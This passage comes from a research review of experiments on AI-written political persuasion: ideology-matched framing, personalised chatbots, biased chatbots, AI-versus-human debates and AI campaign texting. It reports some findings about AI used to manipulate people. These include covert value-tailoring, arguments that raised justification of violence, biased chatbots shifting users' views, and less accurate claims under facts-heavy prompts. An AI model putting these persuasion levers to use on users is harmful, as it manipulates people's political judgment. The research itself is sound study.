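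They also pointed out that several studies on the other side of the argument had not measured attitude change in a randomised experiment. One was *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* by Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024). In its first experiments, 440 and then 804 people rated how persuasive they found ten real Facebook advertisements. People gave higher ratings to advertisements that suited their level of openness to experience, a personality trait. Such ratings may overestimate persuasion, according to *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025).

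For ideology, the reply is partly convincing. GPT-4 often had the reader's party or ideology, which is relevant to a message about NATO. But a political label is only a rough guide to a person's values. A model given only the label "conservative" can't determine whether the reader cares more about loyalty or fairness. In the experiment by Jansson and Strimling, ideology made no further difference once the researchers knew which values people held.

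The next step is to measure each reader's values and have a model write messages that match them. Behl and Zarbock came close to this in a small German experiment, where GPT-4o tailored messages to people's answers about political trade-offs instead of to a political label. They also found no gain over generic messages.

### Customised messages on immigration and schools

Argyle and colleagues compared customised and generic messages in two preregistered experiments in May 2024. The first, with 1,862 Americans, was about immigration, and the second, with 1,819, was about teachers' personal political views in the classroom. Outside the control groups, people who leaned towards one side received arguments for the other. People who started out neutral made up 27% of the first sample and 30% of the second. The researchers intended to choose the side at random for them, but in the immigration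 experiment a programming error made GPT-4 argue for more immigration every time.

One experiment tested four ways of using GPT-4 to persuade people. One group read a generic message, and a second read a message that GPT-4 had customised using their answers about their background and politics. A third had a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued for a position. A fourth had a six-turn conversation in the style of motivational interviewing, a counselling technique in which the interviewer asks questions that help people find their own reasons to change.

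Persuasive effects were mostly between 2.5 and 4 percentage points, and the generic message, the customised message and the direct conversation had similar effects. The interview was often the least persuasive, and on immigration it had no significant effect on attitudes. The researchers had expected the interview to be the most persuasive, followed by the direct conversation, the customised message and the generic message. Customising the message also did not clearly increase participants' willingness to vote for a candidate who held the position it argued for.

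Argyle and colleagues estimate that their design could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 points between treatments. If they assumed the usual 80% power, the margin of error on the difference between customised and generic messages was roughly ±1 to 1.4 points. A gain of 3 points is therefore very unlikely, but the experiments could easily have missed a gain of half a point.

The experiments had no group that received mismatched messages, so they could not show whether any gain came from fit. A more serious problem for studying framing is that the main arguments overlapped, as described earlier, which suggests that GPT-4 adapted the delivery to the reader but kept much the same reasons. A case for a carbon tax that still rests on fairness is hardly ideology-matched, even if its tone is more traditional. The experiments are good evidence that asking a model to customise a message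 adds little, but weaker evidence about the effect of requiring it to argue from different values.

These experiments also bear on whether reframing might reduce hostility between political camps. Neither kind of single message significantly increased people's willingness to see their opponents as reasonable and worthy of respect, even though both moved people towards their opponents' position. Only the conversations about schools had that effect. GPT-4 often argued for tolerance of diversity in those conversations, so that argument may explain the increase, rather than anything about talking to a chatbot.

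### Moral arguments that appeal to both sides

A message can appeal to moral values without being matched to a particular audience. Hendricks et al. tested this kind of message in two studies with a total of 951 Democrats and Republicans. The messages appealed to universal moral concerns, meaning concerns about welfare, rights and fairness that people hold across the political spectrum. Unusually, the studies measured whether people treated a political stance as a sacred value, an absolute moral obligation, and whether they would fight and die for it or justify violence to defend it.

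Short AI-written arguments that appealed to individual rights and fairness increased people's willingness to fight and die and their justification of violence. Part of the increase was associated with a stronger belief that the stance had absolute value. An earlier version of the study, *LLMs Can Fuel Extremist Attitudes Using Universal Moral Framings*, had 917 participants and reported the effect for universal moral concerns in general. The later version mentions only rights and fairness, so the evidence for appeals to welfare seems weaker.

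These arguments drew on concerns both sides share, so the studies can't show whether matching would have added anything. They do suggest that moral framing can make people more extreme in defending a stance, which the usual questions about policy support wouldn't detect. Someone who already fully supports a carbon tax can't score higher on a 0-to-100 scale, but a moral argument might still persuade her that compromise is unacceptable. However, people who say in a survey that they would fight for a cause may not do so.

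### Experiments published in 2026

GPT-4 in 2023 was a much weaker writer than current models, and Hackenburg and Margetts suggested that their result might be a lower bound. Few newer experiments have tested ideology-matched framing with a single message, and the closest ones either combine ideology with other traits or leave it out.

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, used GPT-4.5 to write appeals for six cancer research charities, as posts of up to 280 characters. They sorted American participants by age, gender, religiosity and whether they leaned left or right. Each person saw six posts on one page, three written by GPT-4.5 and three by people. Each set of three contained a personalised, a generic and a falsely personalised post. The falsely personalised post was meant for someone with the opposite profile, so an older, religious, right-leaning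 man would see a post meant for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman. Participants could keep a bonus of ten cents or divide it among the charities.

The first experiment, with 658 people, found a penalty for false personalisation, and the second, with 642, found a gain from correct personalisation, but neither result appeared in both experiments. The results are still more favourable to matching than those of the GPT-4 experiments, and real money, even ten cents, is a better outcome measure than a rating. However, the comparison pools posts by GPT-4.5 with posts by people, and it combines politics with three other traits. It is also easier to appeal for cancer research, which hardly anybody opposes, than to argue with someone about immigration.

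*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026) tested personalisation based on the reader's child. American parents read about two possible climates in 2050, one with strong climate policies and one without. Some read a factual report, some read an AI-written letter as if from an unnamed person in the future, and some read an AI-written letter as if from their own child, which used the child's name, age and location. Compared with the report, the generic letter changed support for a package of climate policies by −0.01 points (95% confidence interval −0.20 to 0.18), and the child's letter changed it by −0.05 (−0.25 to 0.14). The two letters did not differ significantly in their effects on policy support or on donations to a reforestation charity.

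This is only indirect evidence, because personalising a message's sender is different from matching its values to the reader's. The main analysis excluded everyone who had not read both scenarios. This left 659 parents in the report group and only 480 in the group with letters from their child, so the remaining parents may not have been comparable. The letters increased empathy for future generations but also made a good outcome seem less likely, which may have cancelled some of the benefit.

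Other researchers now assume that personalising helps. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) measures attitudes on ten political topics before and after people read a short argument, a design that would suit a test of matching very well. But it compares models at different stages of training, and every persuasive text uses the reader's profile, including political orientation, so the experiment can't show what the profile adds. The researchers justify personalising every persuasive text by citing a large benefit found in an experiment on conversations, which may not carry over to a single text.

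### Why the gains might be so small

One possible reason is that GPT-4 represented its audience's views inaccurately. Hackenburg and colleagues cite an evaluation by Santurkar and colleagues, who compared the opinions expressed by nine language models with those of 22 American demographic groups. None of the models represented the groups' opinions accurately, and telling a model to answer as a member of a group helped only a little. A model that is wrong about what Republicans value will write a poorly matched message, however good its prose. The low rate at which readers recognised the intended party fits this explanation. But the NATO result suggests that GPT-4 was not completely inaccurate, because correct details did much better there than incorrect ones.

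Alternatively, GPT-4 may have written for a stereotype based on the typical member of each group. Training on human feedback can push models towards a group's most common view, so that they portray all Republicans as alike. A Republican who disagrees with that view on vaccines may find the message off-putting. In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers asked six models how far they would endorse messages containing persuasion techniques. The models' answers became more polarised when they played a left-leaning or right-leaning user. The study did not test human readers, but this kind of exaggeration could make a matched message less persuasive.

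There is also slight evidence of this from human readers. Hackenburg and Margetts found that people were 3 percentage points more likely to identify a correctly tailored message as AI-written than a generic one. However, a crude stereotype should be easy to recognise, and most readers of the role-play messages did not recognise the party. GPT-4 may have exaggerated a group's opinions without sounding like its members, but neither experiment measured how stereotyped the messages were.

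The third and best-supported explanation is that the generic messages were hard to beat. In the role-play experiment, generic GPT-4 messages beat those of professional consultants by 3.01 points when arguing for a statement (p = 0.006) and by 2.35 when arguing against one (p = 0.032). The advantage was mostly on right-leaning positions, where the consultants, who were all Democrats, had to argue against their own views. But even on left-leaning positions, GPT-4 roughly equalled them.

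A generic message can also combine the strongest arguments of every kind, while a matched one of the same length is limited to those that suit a particular reader. This would explain why correct tailoring can persuade more than wrong tailoring but less than no tailoring, as it did on NATO. In Hackenburg and Margetts's averages, wrongly tailored messages were about 3 points less persuasive than the generic message, and correctly tailored ones closed a little more than half of that gap.

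It would also help explain why Feinberg and Willer found larger effects, since their matched articles were never compared with such a message. No experiment has tested this explanation directly. A researcher could test it by giving GPT-4 the same list of arguments in every condition and varying only the values it emphasises.

Finally, a real gain may have been too small for these experiments to detect. The role-play experiment had only about 550 people in each group and did not measure their attitudes beforehand. With a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting a 1-point gain takes about 9,800 people per group, or about 3,500 if the researchers also measure attitudes before the message and the two measurements correlate at 0.8. No experiment had close to 9,800 people per group. Only the correctly tailored group in Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment had more than 3,500, and the generic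 group in that experiment had roughly 1,400.

Small samples explain the uncertainty about matched versus mismatched messages better than they explain the lack of a gain over generic ones. In both GPT-4 experiments, matched or correctly tailored messages came out 1 to 2 points ahead of mismatched or wrongly tailored ones. Pooling the two estimates gives 1.3 points, with a confidence interval from just above zero to about 2.6. The pooling is crude because the experiments defined a mismatch differently, but it suggests that readers respond slightly better to messages that fit them.

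The estimated gain in persuasion from ideology-matched messages over generic ones is about zero in one experiment and negative in the other. The interval for Hackenburg and Margetts's negative estimate runs from roughly −3.6 to 0.8, so a larger sample might well have confirmed that matched messages persuade less than generic ones.

These explanations lead to different predictions about newer models. If GPT-4's matched messages relied on mistaken or stereotyped ideas about their readers, a model that portrays conservatives' and liberals' beliefs more accurately should produce a larger gain from matching. If the generic message was already hard to improve on, a better model may not increase that gain, because its generic messages will improve as well.

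## Experiments with chatbots that adapt their arguments

Unlike a leaflet, a chatbot can find out what a person cares about and adapt its argument, instead of guessing from a party label. Suppose a chatbot is arguing for a carbon tax, and a conservative replies that she worries about farmers in her county. The chatbot can then switch from talking about poor households in general to explaining what the refund from the tax would mean for farming families.

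This flexibility makes it harder to isolate the effect of the frame. Researchers can choose which frame each person reads in a fixed message, but in a conversation they control only the chatbot's instructions, and the frame depends partly on what the person writes. People may also reject the frame. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), conservatives who talked to one of the value-framing chatbots were more likely to reject its framing or derail the conversation, often by turning to immigration or distrust of government.

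Researchers can still compare people who were randomly assigned to chatbots with different instructions. Comparing people by the frame they received is riskier. Someone open to persuasion may reveal more about her values, which helps the chatbot match its frame to them, but she might have changed her mind even without a matched frame.

A chatbot with no profile of the reader may still adapt to her replies without being told to, so the generic condition may also be partly personalised. Comparing it with the personalised condition therefore measures only the effect of the extra information or instructions.

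Conversation may also persuade for reasons unrelated to framing. Argyle and colleagues saw no clear benefit from conversation, but in a much larger set of experiments, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that a conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.9 percentage points more than a 200-word message from the same model. The difference was 3.6 points for GPT-4.5. A fair test of matching therefore has to compare conversations that use matched framing with conversations that don't.

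### Adding values to a factual argument

In *Dialogues on Democracy* (2026), Hopkins, Costello and colleagues tested whether knowing a person's values helps a chatbot correct a false belief. Their two experiments involved 1,802 Republicans who believed fraud had affected the 2020 American presidential election. Participants described the fraud they thought had occurred and rated how certain they were. GPT-4 Turbo then tried to change their minds.

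The information-tailored version responded to each person's claim and reasons. The values-tailored version used almost the same prompt, plus a summary of what the person had earlier written about their values and an instruction to fit the arguments to those values without making this obvious. Comparing the two therefore comes close to showing how much tailoring to values adds to an argument that already addresses the person's beliefs.

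Only the first experiment included the values-tailored version. In its comparison group, GPT-4o disputed the fraud claim but was not supposed to use evidence or reasoning. The table shows how much lower people's ratings were after each tailored version than after this plain disagreement.

| Rating from 0 to 100 | Values-tailored | Information-tailored |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that fraud changed the result | −2.4 | −3.7 |
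| Certainty about their own fraud claim | −2.2 | −4.1 |

The information-tailored version did slightly better on both measures, but neither difference was statistically significant. For the belief that fraud changed the result, the difference was 1.3 points (p = 0.56). Its 95% confidence interval, calculated from the standard error, runs from a 1.2-point advantage for adding values to a 3.9-point disadvantage, so a large benefit from adding values is unlikely.

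Hopkins and colleagues conclude that both versions reduced people's confidence in their fraud claims. The evidence is stronger for the information-tailored version. After adjustment for multiple comparisons, the values-tailored version did not differ significantly from plain disagreement on either measure in the first experiment.

This result may not carry over to arguments about policy. Loyalty to one's country has little bearing on whether fraud changed an election, which is a question of fact. Values-based arguments might add more on a policy such as a carbon tax, because that choice depends partly on what people value. The experiment also had no version tailored to the wrong values, so it can't measure the effect of matching.

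### A chatbot that canvasses for transgender rights

In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot version of deep canvassing, in which a canvasser listens to a voter without judgment and encourages them to reflect on their own experiences. In November 2024, the researchers gave 2,877 American adults a moral foundations questionnaire, then randomly assigned about half to discuss transgender rights with GPT-4o for roughly six exchanges. The rest went straight to the final questions.

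GPT-4o was prompted to argue from the moral concerns that mattered most to each person. In one loyalty frame, the chatbot described transgender veterans who had served their country and families who had stood by a transgender relative. In one purity frame, it appealed to human dignity and the teachings of religious leaders.

The table shows the effects immediately after the conversation. The ranges cover different statistical adjustments for participants' backgrounds and for people who dropped out.

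| Outcome | Conversation minus control |
|---|---|
| Warmth towards transgender people (0 to 100) | +3.9 to +5.2 points |
| Agreement with statements supporting transgender rights | +0.09 to +0.13 standard deviations |
| Willingness to act, such as signing a petition | +0.23 to +0.28 standard deviations |

Dropout makes these results less certain. In the conversation group, 12.2% of people left before the final questions, compared with 1.5% of the control group. Under worst-case assumptions about who left, only the effect on willingness to act stays above zero. A week later, most of the effects were much smaller and no longer distinguishable from zero.

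These persuasive effects were all measured against no conversation, so having a friendly chat about fairness with everyone might have worked just as well. Crabtree and colleagues acknowledge this and used the transcripts to look for signs that matching mattered. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash score how heavily GPT-4o relied on each moral foundation in each conversation.

GPT-4o argued mostly from fairness whatever its instructions, and fairness carried the most weight in roughly nine out of ten conversations. Its two main moral foundations matched both of the participant's top two in 36% of conversations, one in 48%, and neither in 16%. It did adapt a little, as loyalty's share of its moral emphasis was about 6 percentage points higher for people with the highest possible loyalty score than for those with the lowest, with their other moral scores held constant.

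People whose conversations matched both of their top two moral foundations ended up about 4.8 points warmer towards transgender people than those whose conversations matched neither (95% confidence interval roughly 1 to 8.5). This estimate adjusts for their initial warmth, their ideology and how much they valued care and fairness, because otherwise it would mostly show that people who value fairness respond to a chatbot that talks about fairness.

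However, Crabtree and colleagues did not randomly assign the degree of matching, so they treat the result as suggestive. A person who mentioned equal treatment early on could have prompted more arguments about equality, and may also have been easier to persuade. The transcripts are firmer evidence that a model told to match someone's values may not do so.

### Personalisation compared with other ways to persuade

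The experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues were large enough to detect very small gains from personalisation. In these experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted seven turns on average.

The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways:

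- They gave the model the person's initial attitude and written reasons for it.
- They trained models on earlier persuasive conversations, about half of which included personal data such as age, ideology and party.
- They used a reward model, a second model that predicted which of several possible replies would persuade the person most, and gave it the same kinds of personal data.

Across these methods, personalisation made conversations 0.43 points more persuasive (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no single method added more than 1 point. This is much stronger evidence of a gain over generic messages than the earlier single-message experiments provided, but the gain was only roughly a twentieth of the average conversation's persuasive effect of 9.4 points.

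The 0.43 points also can't be attributed to ideology, because the first method gave the model no ideological label and the other two combined ideology with many other details. The generic chatbots could learn from people's replies too, which may have reduced the benefit of the extra data.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also tested moral reframing directly. They randomly assigned each conversation one of eight prompts, including one that told the model to connect the position to the audience's core moral values. The moral reframing prompt was significantly less persuasive than a basic prompt that told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. The most persuasive prompt told the model to provide facts and evidence.

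The moral prompt's failure does not show that a matching frame is useless. If the models behaved like GPT-4o in the canvassing experiment, many of them may have talked about fairness to people who cared more about something else. Talking about values could also have left less room for evidence. A model told only to be persuasive could use a moral argument when it suited the person and leave it out otherwise.

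Other changes made far more difference than personal data.

| Change | Gain in persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Giving the system personal data | +0.43 |
| Using a model trained with ten times more computation | +1.59 |
| Asking for facts and evidence instead of using the basic prompt | +2.29 |
| Using a reward model to choose replies, in models with downloadable weights | +2.32 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.50 |

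The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size, so the difference came from further training by OpenAI. The gains in the table are not perfectly comparable, because they come from different sets of models and conversations. The reward model, for example, added only about 0.6 points in models that their developers had already trained extensively. Even so, a campaign that wanted a more persuasive chatbot would gain more from changing the model or asking for evidence than from collecting data about voters.

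### Why personalised GPT-4 did well in debates

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) reported a much more favourable result in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In some debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. They told GPT-4 to use this information to choose persuasive arguments.

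When GPT-4 had personal data about a participant, the odds that the participant would agree more with the opposing side were 81.2% higher than with a human opponent who had no personal data (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%). When GPT-4 did not have the data, the odds were 21.9% higher, which was not statistically significant. Human opponents were not detectably more persuasive when they had the same data.

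The 81.2% figure combines the benefit of personal data with any advantage GPT-4 had over people. Dividing the two odds gives a gain of about 49% over generic GPT-4, which was only just significant (p = 0.04). That gain is still large, so the contrast with the 0.43 points found by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues needs explaining.

| | Salvi and colleagues | Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
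| Task | Timed debate in which participants argued for an assigned side | Open conversation about the participant's own view |
| Personal data | Five demographic details and political affiliation | Initial attitude and, depending on the method, written reasons, demographics, ideology and party |
| Outcome | One question with five possible answers | Three questions answered from 0 to 100 |
| Participants | 900 | 76,977 |

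The task may explain part of the gap. Salvi and colleagues assigned sides at random, so some people had to defend a position they disagreed with. In every condition except personalised GPT-4, participants tended to move towards their assigned side. Part of personalised GPT-4's advantage may therefore have come from stopping people from persuading themselves, which was less of an issue in open conversations.

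GPT-4's messages in the debates were also very short, at one or two sentences per stage. It had room for only one or two arguments, and knowing something about the opponent could have helped it choose them. A chatbot that can write several paragraphs can include arguments for many kinds of reader. This would explain why personal data helped more in the debates, but neither study tested this explanation.

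Better data is an unlikely explanation, because GPT-4 had less information about its opponents in the debates than some of the chatbots had in the larger experiments. It had no measure of its opponents' moral values. The debates also did not isolate the effect of ideology, since political affiliation was only one of six details provided, and no debater was given false details about an opponent.

The studies report their outcomes differently, which makes the contrast look bigger than it is. A change in odds can sound large even when people move only slightly along a scale. In a simpler analysis, personalised GPT-4 shifted opinions 0.36 points more than an ordinary human opponent did, which is 9% of the range on a scale from 1 to 5. That is still far more than 0.43 points out of 100, although the 9% again includes any general advantage of GPT-4 over people.

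Chance may account for much of the rest. Only 150 people debated personalised GPT-4, and small studies that find a statistically significant effect tend to overestimate its size. The much larger experiments give a better estimate of what personal data adds to an ordinary political conversation. It may still add more when messages are short or people are defending a side, as in the debates.

### Whose side the chatbot seems to be on

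People may also have views about the chatbot's own politics, which are separate from the message's stance and frame. A conservative could dismiss even a patriotic argument for a carbon tax because she thinks the company behind the chatbot is liberal.

In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) varied this belief while keeping the chatbot's instructions the same. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one view that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each person had a three-round conversation with GPT-4.1, which was told to persuade them of the economists' view without making up evidence.

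Before the conversation, one group received no information about bias. Another read a general warning that AI systems can be biased. A third read that the sources used to train ChatGPT leaned towards the party they opposed. The fourth read the same warning as the third, along with facts about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from the opposing party. For example, Republicans read that he had donated to Joe Biden's campaign, and Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund.

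| Warning | Average fall in agreement with the mistaken view (0 to 4) | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | |
| Training sources favour the other party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, with details about Altman | 0.86 | 28% |

The confidence interval for the 28% reduction runs from 16% to 40%. The general warning had no detectable effect, so the loss came from suggesting that the chatbot favoured the other party, rather than from any mention of bias. The strongest warning also reduced, from 34.4% to 22.1%, the share of people who completely abandoned their original view. It had a similar effect on Democrats and Republicans.

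People who saw the strongest warning also wrote more and argued more with the chatbot. This fits the idea, discussed earlier, that a message from the other side makes readers defensive. But the chatbot kept most of its persuasive effect, so people who distrusted its politics still responded to its arguments.

DiGiuseppe and Robison did not tell any participants that the chatbot favoured their own party, so the results can't show whether apparent agreement makes it more persuasive. They also did not vary how the arguments were framed. An experiment that combined each of their warnings with both ideologically matched and mismatched arguments would show whether appealing to a reader's own values can still persuade her when she thinks the chatbot is biased against her.

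*Artificial Ideologies*, presented at a sociology conference in August 2026, examines assistants that share the user's views. In its first experiment, 483 people talked to an assistant that either agreed with their views on politics, race or gender or presented itself as neutral. They were more willing to let the like-minded assistant make decisions, and this was statistically accounted for by their rating it as more objective. Conservatives responded especially strongly to agreement about politics and race.

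In the second experiment, 636 people talked to an aligned or neutral assistant, which then gave them a message that went against their views before they voted on a proposed zoning measure. Liberals who received its recommendation were less likely to support the measure, while conservatives' support did not change. The change among liberals suggests that the recommendation persuaded them, but it does not show that an aligned assistant is more persuasive than a neutral one.

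In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave the chatbot itself a political bias. They had 299 Democrats and Republicans discuss unfamiliar policies with a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, without telling them which one. Participants also divided a city budget among public safety, education, veterans and welfare, and could revise their choices after talking to the chatbot.

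The biased chatbots often persuaded members of the other party. Compared with Democrats who talked to the neutral version, those who talked to the conservative one moved towards conservative positions on both kinds of topic. In the budget task, they cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised spending on veterans by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal version cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0.

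The liberal and conservative chatbots argued for different positions, so this was not a test of framing. It does suggest that people will accept political advice from the other side when they know little about the subject. Most participants began the policy task by asking what the policy was, much as they would use a search engine.

Participants who recognised the chatbot's bias were no less influenced by it, though this finding is only a correlation. It does not necessarily contradict DiGiuseppe and Robison's results, because the two studies measured different things. A warning before the conversation can make someone argue from the start, whereas a person who notices bias partway through may already have accepted some of the advice.

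### More information, delivered faster

Chatbots may persuade mainly because they supply many facts and arguments. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues counted the factual claims in their chatbot conversations and found that chatbots tended to be more persuasive under prompts that led them to make more claims. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information prompt and fewer than 10 with other prompts.

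The information prompt produced more claims, but fact-checking rated only 62% of them as accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. Telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive, so false claims do not seem to explain the gain in persuasion.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this explanation by slowing the AI down. Their first experiment compared leading models with several groups of human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters who had researched the issues beforehand. The models moved people's attitudes 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The models' replies were 294 words long and came almost instantly, while the debaters' replies were 54 words long and took about a minute and a half.

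In a second experiment, the researchers limited some of the AI systems to replies of human length and speed. They also coached 43 of the debaters by letting them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The unrestricted AI still beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points, but the restricted AI tied with them (a difference of 0.0 points, confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

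The restriction cut the average number of factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. On scales from 0 to 100, it also lowered people's ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned by nearly 12 points each, and their ratings of how well the AI understood them by about 7. If the advantage had come mainly from a better understanding of each person, that last rating should have fallen the most.

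Human persuaders gained no clear benefit from focusing on values either. In 71% of their conversations, they reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts, but these conversations were no more persuasive than those that relied mainly on information. But the persuaders chose their own approaches, and may have turned to values when facts seemed unlikely to work.

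The evidence that the number of claims matters is strong but incomplete. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, AI had no clear advantage over people. But the restriction changed the length and speed of replies as well as the number of claims, and the researchers did not randomly assign the number of claims on its own.

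Experiments on false beliefs also support the information explanation. In *Just the facts*, 1,297 people talked with GPT-4 about a conspiracy theory they believed. The conversations still weakened their belief when GPT-4 offered factual information without otherwise trying to persuade them. In the second experiment by Hopkins and colleagues, the information-tailored conversation lowered people's certainty about their fraud claims by 4.4 points compared with a chat about cats and dogs. When the chatbot simply disagreed, this time with an explicit ban on using facts, their certainty did not fall.

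None of this rules out a benefit from matching. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues suggest that making more claims may work partly by raising the chance that people hear an argument they are receptive to. If so, a generic conversation would be hard to improve on for the same reason as a generic message, because it can include arguments that suit either side.

If that is right, matching should matter more when a chatbot can make only a few claims. A researcher could test this by limiting every chatbot to the same number of claims and randomly assigning each one to choose claims that appeal to the person's values, claims that appeal to opposing values, or claims without regard to values. None of these experiments did so.

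## Evidence from advertising, campaigns and chatbots in use

Most of the experiments so far paid people to read a message or talk to a chatbot. Someone who sees the same argument for a carbon tax on her phone may scroll past it or see an opponent's reply a minute later. Evidence from real advertising and campaigns could show whether matched messages still work under those conditions, and whether they change people's behavior as well as their survey answers.

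Evidence from advertising, campaigns and chatbots in use rarely isolates the effect of the frame. A campaign that writes a patriotic version of its advertisement often also changes the picture and the audience, and a platform's software then decides who sees it. Because votes are secret, researchers usually have to measure clicks, replies or survey answers instead. Even the randomised doorstep experiment with abortion-rights canvassers could not separate the effect of the tailored argument from that of the rest of the conversation.

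### Personalised advertisements on Facebook and Instagram

In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026) ran AI-written advertisements on Meta's platforms to promote a travel article from The Guardian. They tailored the advertisements to age and sex rather than ideology, so the study is only indirect evidence about ideology-matched framing.

The language models personalised the text by adapting its tone to the audience, adding themes associated with that audience (such as nostalgia for older adults), or emphasising details of the article that the audience might like. Adding themes and emphasising details are the closest to framing, because they change the reasons given for reading the article. The researchers also ran a generic version and one with only a picture. The table shows what percentage of the people reached in Britain interacted with each version,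 for example by liking or sharing it.

| Audience | Picture only | Generic | Adapted tone | Added themes | Selected details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 26 | 21 | 27 | 26 | 25 |
| Men | 21 | 22 | 20 | 24 | 21 |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 24 | 20 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Aged 55 and over | 13 | 19 | 14 | 20 | 19 |

No kind of personalisation significantly raised engagement overall, and adapting the tone significantly reduced it among older adults. Women and young adults engaged about 6 points more with the adapted tone than with the generic text, but the picture alone did almost as well, so the wording may have had little effect. Each version reached only about 500 to 800 people, so the margin of error on the difference between two versions is roughly 5 points, and the study could easily have missed a modest gain.

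Meta's split test is also not a true randomised experiment. It divides the audience into one group for each version, but within each group Meta's software shows the advertisement to the people it expects to engage. The versions can therefore reach different kinds of people, and a gap in engagement may come from the wording, the delivery or both. So El Fraihi and colleagues don't treat their results as estimates of how much personalisation persuades an individual. The results show what an advertiser would get, including a lower price. Among young adults, each interaction cost €0.10 with the adapted tone and €0.13 with the generic text.

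The researchers also asked 800 people from the same four groups to choose between the versions with text. About 42% of women found the generic version the most appealing, more than chose any other version, but it had the lowest engagement among women in the live test. Older adults thought people like themselves would prefer the adapted tone, even though it put older adults off. Earlier sections showed that ratings can exaggerate the benefit of matching, but most groups here preferred the generic text, so ratings do not always exaggerate it.

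### How wording changes who sees a message

In a separate test, El Fraihi and colleagues set no target audience and let Meta's software choose who saw each advertisement. They found that wording alone could shift the audience by about 8 percentage points. With only a picture, 62.7% of the people reached were men. With text in a tone meant for women, that share fell to 54.4%. Text with details chosen for young adults raised their share from 41% to 49%.

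Sometimes the audience shifted away from the group the advertiser wanted to reach. Older adults made up 14% of the audience for the picture, but only 8% when the text used a tone or themes meant for them. The researchers suggest that if the software does not already associate an article with a group, personalised wording can't overcome this and may narrow the audience further.

The same might be true of political advertisements, since earlier audits of Meta found that delivery can differ by political leaning. A patriotic case for a carbon tax might reach more conservatives even if the advertiser doesn't target them, or fewer if the delivery software predicts that conservatives will ignore anything about carbon taxes.

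Either shift would bias a simple field test of framing. Suppose 40% of liberals and 20% of conservatives click on an advertisement for the tax, whichever frame it uses. An audience that is half liberal would have a click rate of 30%, and one that is 42% liberal would have a click rate of 28.4%. The 1.6-point gap would look like an effect of the frame, although the frame changed nobody's behaviour. This gap is also about as large as the differences between matched and mismatched messages in the GPT-4 experiments.

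### AI text messages in the 2026 campaigns

In the 2026 American midterm elections, some campaigns, including that of the West Virginia Democrat Ace Parsi, used AI to hold text conversations with voters. According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), a person almost always writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes systems that are loaded with campaign-approved material and can hold thousands of conversations a day. These systems record what voters care about and sometimes try to change voters' minds.

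Vector Political, a firm that specialises in such texts, told NPR that it had sent 2.5 million messages in 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. A rival, Convos, worked for a Democratic-aligned group in Wisconsin's Supreme Court race, where it texted more than 1 million voters and had more than 10,000 conversations in under three weeks, according to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* (2026). Both firms had about one conversation for every hundred messages sent or voters texted.

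These figures measure use and don't show whether the messages persuaded anyone. Chris Taylor, the candidate Convos supported, won by a large margin, but KSL does not compare voters who received texts with similar voters who did not. People who reply to a campaign may also be unusually interested in politics or already on its side.

The reports are also weak evidence about ideology-matched framing, because none describes a campaign telling its system to argue from each voter's ideology. Campaigns do use what they learn from the conversations to shape later messages, and a system that learns a conservative voter worries about farms could use this to choose an argument for a carbon tax. But a system can also answer a question about farms without appealing to conservative values.

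Voters don't see most of the consultants' other uses of AI. In the American Association of Political Consultants' *2026 Member Survey* (2026), 37% named summarising research, news or transcripts among the most valuable uses, up from 24% a year earlier, while 20% named writing emails, texts or fundraising appeals, down from 26%. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reports that 64% of Republican consultants and 49% of Democratic ones used AI daily. Some Republicans tested advertisements on simulated voters made by the company Aaru. Feroz and Kunst found that simulated readers' responses overstated the effect of reframed headlines, so a good result in such a test is weak evidence that an advertisement will persuade real voters.

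### The cost of getting someone to talk

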